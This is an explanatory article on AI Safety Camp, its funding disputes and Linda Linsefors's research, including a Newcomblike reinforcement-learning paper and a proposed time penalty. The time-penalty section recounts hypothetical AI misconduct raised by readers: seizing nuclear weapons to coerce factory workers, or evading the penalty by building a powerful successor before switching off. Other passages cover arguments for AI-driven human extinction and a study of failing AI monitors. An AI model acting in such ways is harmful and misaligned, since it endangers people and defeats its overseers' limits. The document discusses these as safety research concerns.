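Some potential donors also objected to Ellen's views. He argues that the problem of controlling artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) is probably unsolvable, and he wants to stop its development. He no longer considers himself part of the effective altruism community, and has publicly criticised Open Philanthropy and alignment researchers for helping AI companies. Since AISC9 he has run a separate area of the camp for projects on stopping or pausing AI. Linsefors, who ran the other area, thinks alignment is probably possible but needs more time.

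Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was the bluntest critic. He called "stop AI" a reasonable position, but said his main reason for not funding the camp was that he thought Ellen made incomprehensible arguments with great confidence and did not take correction. He thought, without much confidence, that recent editions had been worse as a result, and said he had heard three or four conversations in which people hesitated to take part because of Ellen.

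Linsefors replied that each organiser accepted projects independently, that Ellen had not accepted any project she would have rejected, and that organisers had little to do with a project once it began. Lucius Bushnaq, an AISC6 alumnus who went on to Apollo Research, had argued at length with Ellen about Ellen's technical views and thought they were wrong. He still considered AISC6 fantastic and the later camps obviously worth running, and he gave $5,500 to the AISC11 appeal. Ellen objected that his critics were judging him without saying which step of his argument failed.

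Another donor, Austin Chen, gave $1,000 but held back from giving more, partly because he found the stop/pause framing polarising. Ellen replied that 2024 and 2025 had each included about five stop/pause projects and about five times as many of other kinds. That was a good answer at the time, but it is weaker now because AISC11 had ten stop/pause projects and 19 others.

I think the critics have shown that Ellen's reputation cost the camp money, but not that it made the camp worse. Habryka's evidence came from private conversations. Applications rose by about three-quarters between AISC9 and AISC10, so people probably weren't avoiding the programme in large numbers, though a few of the strongest candidates could have stayed away without affecting the total. The 44 feedback forms from AISC9 don't settle the question either, because people who never applied didn't fill one in.

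Leong, who had returned as a research lead, wanted the organisers to filter projects more strictly because newcomers are badly placed to judge which ones matter. Linsefors replied that a sensible theory of impact was already one of the main criteria. That is a real test but a deliberately loose one, because she believes the solution to alignment may be something nobody has thought of and that people should be free to follow their own ideas.

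### After AISC10

Linsefors stepped back to adviser after AISC10 because, she said, she gets restless when she runs the same thing too many times and she wanted to do other things. She has since gone back to research. Ellen now runs the camp with Robert Kralisch, who joined for AISC10. Kralisch has a background in cognitive science and evaluates and supports the projects outside Ellen's area.

AISC11 ran from January to April 2026. *AI Safety Camp 11* (2025) listed more than 25 projects, including a YouTube channel about losing control of AI, a simulated market in permits for computing power, and a study of when the simple classifiers that monitor AI models fail. The organisers scheduled the teams' final talks for *MAISU 2026*, an open online conference from 24 to 27 April.

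By about January 2026 the organisers were raising money for AISC12. Manifund's *12th edition of AI Safety Camp* put the basic cost at up to $126,000, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund matching donations until the end of March. Applications to join teams had opened by November in each of the previous three years, but by early December 2026 there was no sign of a call for a 2027 edition. A January start therefore looks unlikely, although in November Ellen's Manifund profile still described him as coordinating the programme.

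## Linda Linsefors's research and her writing on what should be researched

Linsefors helped run the first camp and also did research there. She was on the Safe AF team with James Bell, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse. They studied how a reinforcement learning agent behaves when its environment responds to how it tends to act. The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted their paper for a spotlight presentation in 2021.

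### Environments that react to the learner

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same every day, and careful driving probably looks better because it causes fewer accidents. But if many such cars always drive carefully, people find out and start cutting them off. Journeys get much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The random experiment misleads because it tests the car's actions one at a time, while people respond to how it generally drives.

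In the usual model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the agent's action. Bell and colleagues let them also depend on the agent's policy $\pi$, which is the probability that it takes each action in each state. They call this a Newcomblike decision process, after Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the puzzle, a person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. A good predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box. Otherwise, the predictor has left it empty.

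The paper has a small version with simpler rewards. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes one box. Taking one box earns 10 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, which is $10p$ on average. Taking both earns 15 with probability $p$ and otherwise 5, which is $5 + 10p$ on average. So taking both is always better by 5, whatever $p$ is. But the average reward for the whole policy is

$$p \cdot 10p + (1-p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p$$

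and this is highest when $p = 1$. An agent that always takes one box earns 10, and an agent that always takes both earns 5.

The agents in the paper are value-based. They estimate how much reward each action brings, and over time they choose the action with the highest estimate more and more reliably. The main theorem is that if such an agent's policy settles down and its estimates become accurate, that policy must be "ratifiable". A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. The theorem holds because if another action were better, an agent that kept exploring would eventually notice and change its policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, so the only policy the agent can settle on earns half of what it could have earned.

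This depends on what the predictor can see. In most versions of the puzzle, it predicts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, so a learner could find out from experience that taking one box pays better. Bell and colleagues thought their version was more realistic for AI, because a program can act more or less at random while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities.

In some environments the agent never settles. In the Death in Damascus problem, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who can predict his policy, goes wherever he expects the man to be. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. An agent that nearly always takes the action it currently rates highest can't do that, so it keeps switching. Agents whose choices change smoothly with their estimates can do better. The team tested one on a version where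 the best policy was to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, with at least 20,000 runs at each setting. It reliably found that policy if the randomness in its choices decreased slowly enough. But the team also constructed a problem with three actions and proved that such an agent almost surely never settles in it.

The theorem applies widely, since most well-designed value-based agents should meet its conditions. It doesn't cover policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and which companies often use to train language models. Bell and colleagues suggested that learning the value of whole policies instead of single actions might avoid the problem, but they did not know how practical that would be.

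Other researchers have extended work on the subject. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) generalised the model to environments that react to what the agent would have done after a completely different history. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) returns to Newcomb's problem and argues that causal and evidential decision theory, the two standard theories of rational choice, both get its causal structure wrong.

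### A penalty on time

Linsefors has also proposed a way to stop an AI from pursuing a goal too hard. She reasoned that an AI that optimises without limit needs a goal that is exactly right. If something limits the AI, the goal only has to be almost right, which she thought much easier to achieve. One such limit is a penalty on side effects, like the one Turner and his colleagues tested in the Gran Canaria gridworlds. She thought it almost impossible to define such a penalty without referring to human values, because the world can change in so many ways, though one reader asked why Turner's penalty would need them. She suggested penalising time instead, because it is a single quantity and has nothing to do with values.

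The AI gets a score $U(T)$ for the state of the world at one moment $T$, and the score has an upper and a lower limit. The AI chooses $T$ itself and tries to maximise

$$U(T) - \lambda T$$

where $\lambda$ is a cost per hour set by the engineer. The AI could always stop immediately and score at least $U_{\min}$, so it never gains by running for longer than

$$T_{\max} = \frac{U_{\max} - U_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

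For example, suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.01 per hour and $U(T) = 1 - e^{-T/10}$, with $T$ in hours, so the AI progresses quickly at first and then slows down. The AI should stop when its rate of progress falls to 0.01 per hour, which happens when $0.1e^{-T/10} = 0.01$, or after $10 \ln 10 \approx 23$ hours. By then it has scored 0.9 out of a possible 1. The upper limit is 100 hours. A fixed deadline would be simpler, but the engineer would have to know in advance when the work would stop being worthwhile.

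One reader objected that haste can itself cause harm. If an AI's task is to get a widget made and ordering the parts in the normal way takes weeks, it might do better to take control of nuclear weapons and hold the world to ransom until everyone at the factory works non-stop. Another reader pointed out that the AI could keep $T$ small by building a powerful successor and then switching itself off. Linsefors wanted $T$ to be physical time so that the AI could not avoid the penalty by delegating work, but this doesn't limit what the successor does after $T$.

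Another objection was that an AI searching for the best possible plan and stopping time is still optimising very hard. The example above supports this. If the AI works a hundred times faster, so that $U(T) = 1 - e^{-10T}$, it stops after about 41 minutes, but by then it has reached 99.9% of the maximum instead of 90%. With the same $\lambda$, the penalty restrains a fast AI less than a slow one, although people would most want to restrain the fast ones. An engineer could raise $\lambda$, but would need to know how fast the AI was, and if $\lambda$ is too high, the AI does nothing useful.

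Linsefors acknowledged that the penalty would do little about side effects that nobody had thought to specify, and that a single moment $T$ is not well defined in general relativity. She also worried that after $T$, an AI that was not quite certain $T$ had passed might keep working because of the small chance that it had not, and behave more and more strangely. So she suggested rewarding it for being switched off. The best definition of "off" she could find was that a person shown the future world would agree that the AI and all its successors had stopped. She recommended a similar test of whether the world was in good order. Her definition of "off" covers successors in principle, but a reader objected that it leaves all the difficulty to human judgement. Another reader thought the penalty would work well as an addition to other precautions, which seems about right.

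### Events and support for newcomers, 2018 to 2023

Linsefors took part in the Prague camp on a team with Jan Kulveit and Alexey Turchin that looked at hidden assumptions about human values. She then ran two events at the EA Hotel in Blackpool in August 2019. A participant's account, *TAISU 2019 Field Report* (2019), describes a "learning-by-doing" workshop that she organised and led with Davide Zagami, who had just co-written the wireheading paper. MIRI sponsored the workshop, so *Two AI Safety events at EA Hotel in August* advertised it as free.

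The second event was the Technical AI Safety Unconference (TAISU), from 22 to 25 August. At an unconference, participants fill an empty schedule themselves. Linsefors wanted a high level of discussion, so *TAISU* asked for some previous involvement in AI safety, and attending AI Safety Camp was enough. She planned another for May 2020 and reserved at least half the places for people already working in the field. Because of the pandemic she moved it online, a few days after AISC4 ended. *Web-TAISU* (2020) kept almost the same format with shorter days, and particularly encouraged people to present early ideas they did not yet understand well enough to write up.

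According to the EA Forum's page on *AI Safety Support*, Linsefors announced the organisation, which was for people entering the field, in November 2020. She was one of two people who had spent most of their working time on it since that spring and summer. They held online discussion days twice a month and started a mentoring scheme. Third-year doctoral students could be mentors, because the field was so new that they were already more senior than most people in it. In July 2023 JJ Hepburn announced in *Shutting down AI Safety Support* that the organisation was paused indefinitely. By then Linsefors was organising the camp again.

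### The 2023 project list

On 27 September 2023, while the organisers were looking for research leads for AISC9, Linsefors posted a list of projects that she wanted somebody to do. She thought they would do some good, but did not present them as the most important in the field. She thought people should choose projects mainly by what suits them, and she didn't mind whether they worked through the camp or independently.

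One suggestion was an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work on a question together, such as whether anyone can align an AI far more capable than humans. A research lead would publish a position, and anyone who disagreed could apply to join the team. Linsefors wanted both sides to start with strong convictions, because she thought people with weak ones would miss important ways of looking at the problem. The camp's format suits this well, since a team has months to work through a disagreement, rather than the hour or two of a public debate.

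Another project was for people who think alignment is impossible, or at least out of reach for the next couple of decades. Linsefors asked which capabilities humanity should never allow, and at what level, if it has to settle for less capable AI.

### Substrate-needs convergence

The list began with substrate-needs convergence, an argument that Ellen has promoted for several years. Linsefors summarised it roughly like this:

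1. If an AI is complex enough to maintain its own components without help, natural selection will start to act on them.
2. Selection will favour components that bring about the conditions needed for artificial self-replication.
3. Any artificial general intelligence will be complex enough for this to happen.

Therefore natural selection will push the AI towards self-replication, and the AI can't stay aligned with any other goal. Selection changes the AI's behaviour whether or not it adopts replication as a goal. Linsefors thought this was a real risk, but did not know whether it meant lasting alignment was impossible or was one more problem to solve.

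Ellen goes much further in *The convergent dynamic we missed*, arguing that artificial general intelligence would necessarily cause the extinction of all humans. His argument needs two more premises. The first is that machines and people need different conditions. Hardware can withstand a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can, and making it requires extreme ones, so machines that changed the planet to suit themselves would make it uninhabitable for people. The second is that no built-in control method can detect and correct most of the effects that an AI's components have on their surroundings. The philosopher Forrest Landry, Ellen's mentor, estimated that the process would take less than 500 years. The reasons given include that machines could reuse existing code and factories instead of evolving from nothing, and could replace hardware within months. *Substrate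 Needs Convergence* concludes that the only way to be safe from such an AI is not to build it.

Most of the debate is about error correction. In a comment on Linsefors's list, one reader pointed out that natural selection needs variation to act on, and that error-correcting codes can make copying errors as rare as anyone likes. For example, if a computer stores each bit three times and takes a majority vote, an error rate of one in a million falls to about three in a trillion.

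Linsefors agreed with a reader that the main question was how low error rates could go, but she wanted to count randomness from interacting with the outside world as well as hardware errors. She noted that a small change in an intelligent system's motivation could cause a large change in its behaviour. Another reply to the same reader was that Claude Shannon's theorem on reliable communication covers a single channel, whereas an AI in the world exchanges signals with its surroundings in countless ways. An error-correcting code that catches a flipped bit may miss a malicious program whose bits are all intact. Ellen adds that error correction is a form of selection, because it removes the harmful variants it can detect and leaves the others to spread.

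In the comments on *The Control Problem*, which Ellen wrote as part of an AISC8 project, a critic objected that an AI aligned at the start could design a sturdier successor, with enough error-correcting codes to prevent almost all corruption until the end of the universe. Ellen replied that the critic was attributing a "magical quality" to such codes, and that the burden of proof lay with anyone who claimed the machinery would be safe.

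Ellen is right that the coding theorem doesn't settle the matter. An error-correcting code uses redundancy to recover the data that went into it, whether or not that data was safe, so it gives no protection when an AI learns something harmful or meets a new situation. But this only shows that nobody can guarantee perfect control. To show that extinction is inevitable, Ellen would also have to show that harmful variants spread faster than the AI can find and remove them, even when it looks for new kinds of fault. His post gives reasons why machine evolution would be faster than biological evolution, but it doesn't calculate how that speed compares with the speed of correction. The figure of 500 years is therefore a guess about a process whose existence is still disputed.

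Ellen helped to edit *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary of the argument. One of its critics similarly said that everything possible will happen given infinite time, so what matters is whether this would happen within any period that people care about. The critic thought it would require an incompetent superintelligence that had not put enough effort into monitoring its own parts. In the discussion of Linsefors's list, a reader suggested that people might accept the risk if the process were slow enough, and she said she would love somebody to investigate whether it could be slowed that much. This is probably the most useful version of the project, because it involves studying how fast the process would happen instead of arguing about impossibility.

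She also used cancer as an analogy. Human cells mostly don't defect, the immune system attacks those that do, and medicine helps when the immune system fails. If all these defences fail, only one person dies. But if a single AI ran the world, nobody would survive its "cancer", so its defences would have to be perfect. In her view, having many AIs would not help, because they would compete with each other and natural selection would act on them directly. When the reader said that many people recommend having lots of competing AIs, she answered that her conclusion seemed fairly obvious to her but she did not know how to get it across.

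### End goals and research agendas

The last project on the list was a map of what different people in AI safety are ultimately trying to achieve. What Linsefors called "classical alignment research" aims to build one aligned superintelligence that would solve humanity's remaining problems and protect people from harmful AIs. Other people work on regulation and international coordination, but they rarely say whether they want more time to build that superintelligence or want humans to stay in control permanently. She suspected that some disagreements about research were really about these aims.

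She wanted somebody to record the aims before anyone argued about which was right. She did not want the field to agree on one yet, because nobody knows what is possible, and people who prepare for different outcomes keep more options open. Recording the aims also makes sense because the projects on her list depend on each other. If substrate-needs convergence is true, the classical aim is unachievable, since even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would eventually drift. Much research that looks useful now would only postpone the problem, and research on limits to capability would become more important. A map of end goals would show which research agendas would lose the most value in that case.

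Linsefors has collected some of the material for such a map in *Lots of Links*, a reference page last updated in December 2024. It lists 15 entries under technical research agendas and five under governance, from MIRI's work on the theory of agents to a research programme based on neuroscience, but doesn't sort them by end goal. On the same page, she warns readers not to apply for jobs at companies that are advancing AI capabilities, and not to assume that safety roles there are good places to work. In a later comment, she argued that safety researchers have sometimes helped to advance capabilities because they underestimated their own influence, telling themselves that an idea was obvious or that somebody else would soon publish it.

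In *My guess for the most cost effective AI Safety projects*, posted in January 2024, Linsefors expected governments to fund evaluations of AI models, interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and prestigious academics. She thought they would neglect obscure research directions, training outside universities, and people without standard credentials, so private donors should look for projects in those areas. She recommended online services that a small team can provide to very many people, such as the camp, and research hubs in cheap places. She called this a guess and disclosed her role at the camp. One reader noted that all her suggestions were for building up the field and asked for an example of an obscure research direction.

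### What the camp is for

Linsefors ranked the camp's purposes in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*. She put learning by doing first, finding collaborators and starting new teams second, and the direct results of projects third, ahead of letting people test whether the work suits them. She ranked results low because three months of part-time work is not long, especially when a team must spend some of it getting to know each other. She still wanted every project to aim for a real effect on the world, largely because people learn from the attempt.

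This is a more modest view of what a camp can produce than the 2018 proposal's, which put research leading to published papers first among its aims. Linsefors based her ranking on what former participants say they value, including comments on a fundraising page. People who got little from the camp seldom write such comments, but the ranking fits the camp's record. Most teams have produced blog posts or software, and only a few have produced influential papers.

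She also argued that newcomers can do useful research without mentors. An experienced mentor speeds things up, she wrote, but if mentors were necessary, AI safety could never have got started. The field has few senior people, and they have less know-how to pass on than senior physicists do. She also thought it useful for some junior people to try their own ideas, because they may explore directions that a mentor would have steered them away from.

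The first of these points shows only that some people can manage without a mentor. The people who started the field were unusual, and most newcomers may need more help. The Newcomblike paper supports her only in part. The first camp had no significant involvement from mentors, but Oesterheld was already writing about learning and Newcomb's problem in 2018, so the team had somebody who knew the subject. She also mentions a former participant who doubted they were clever enough for AI safety research, tried it at the camp and now does it full time, but that person attended AISC6, the only edition that relied on mentors.
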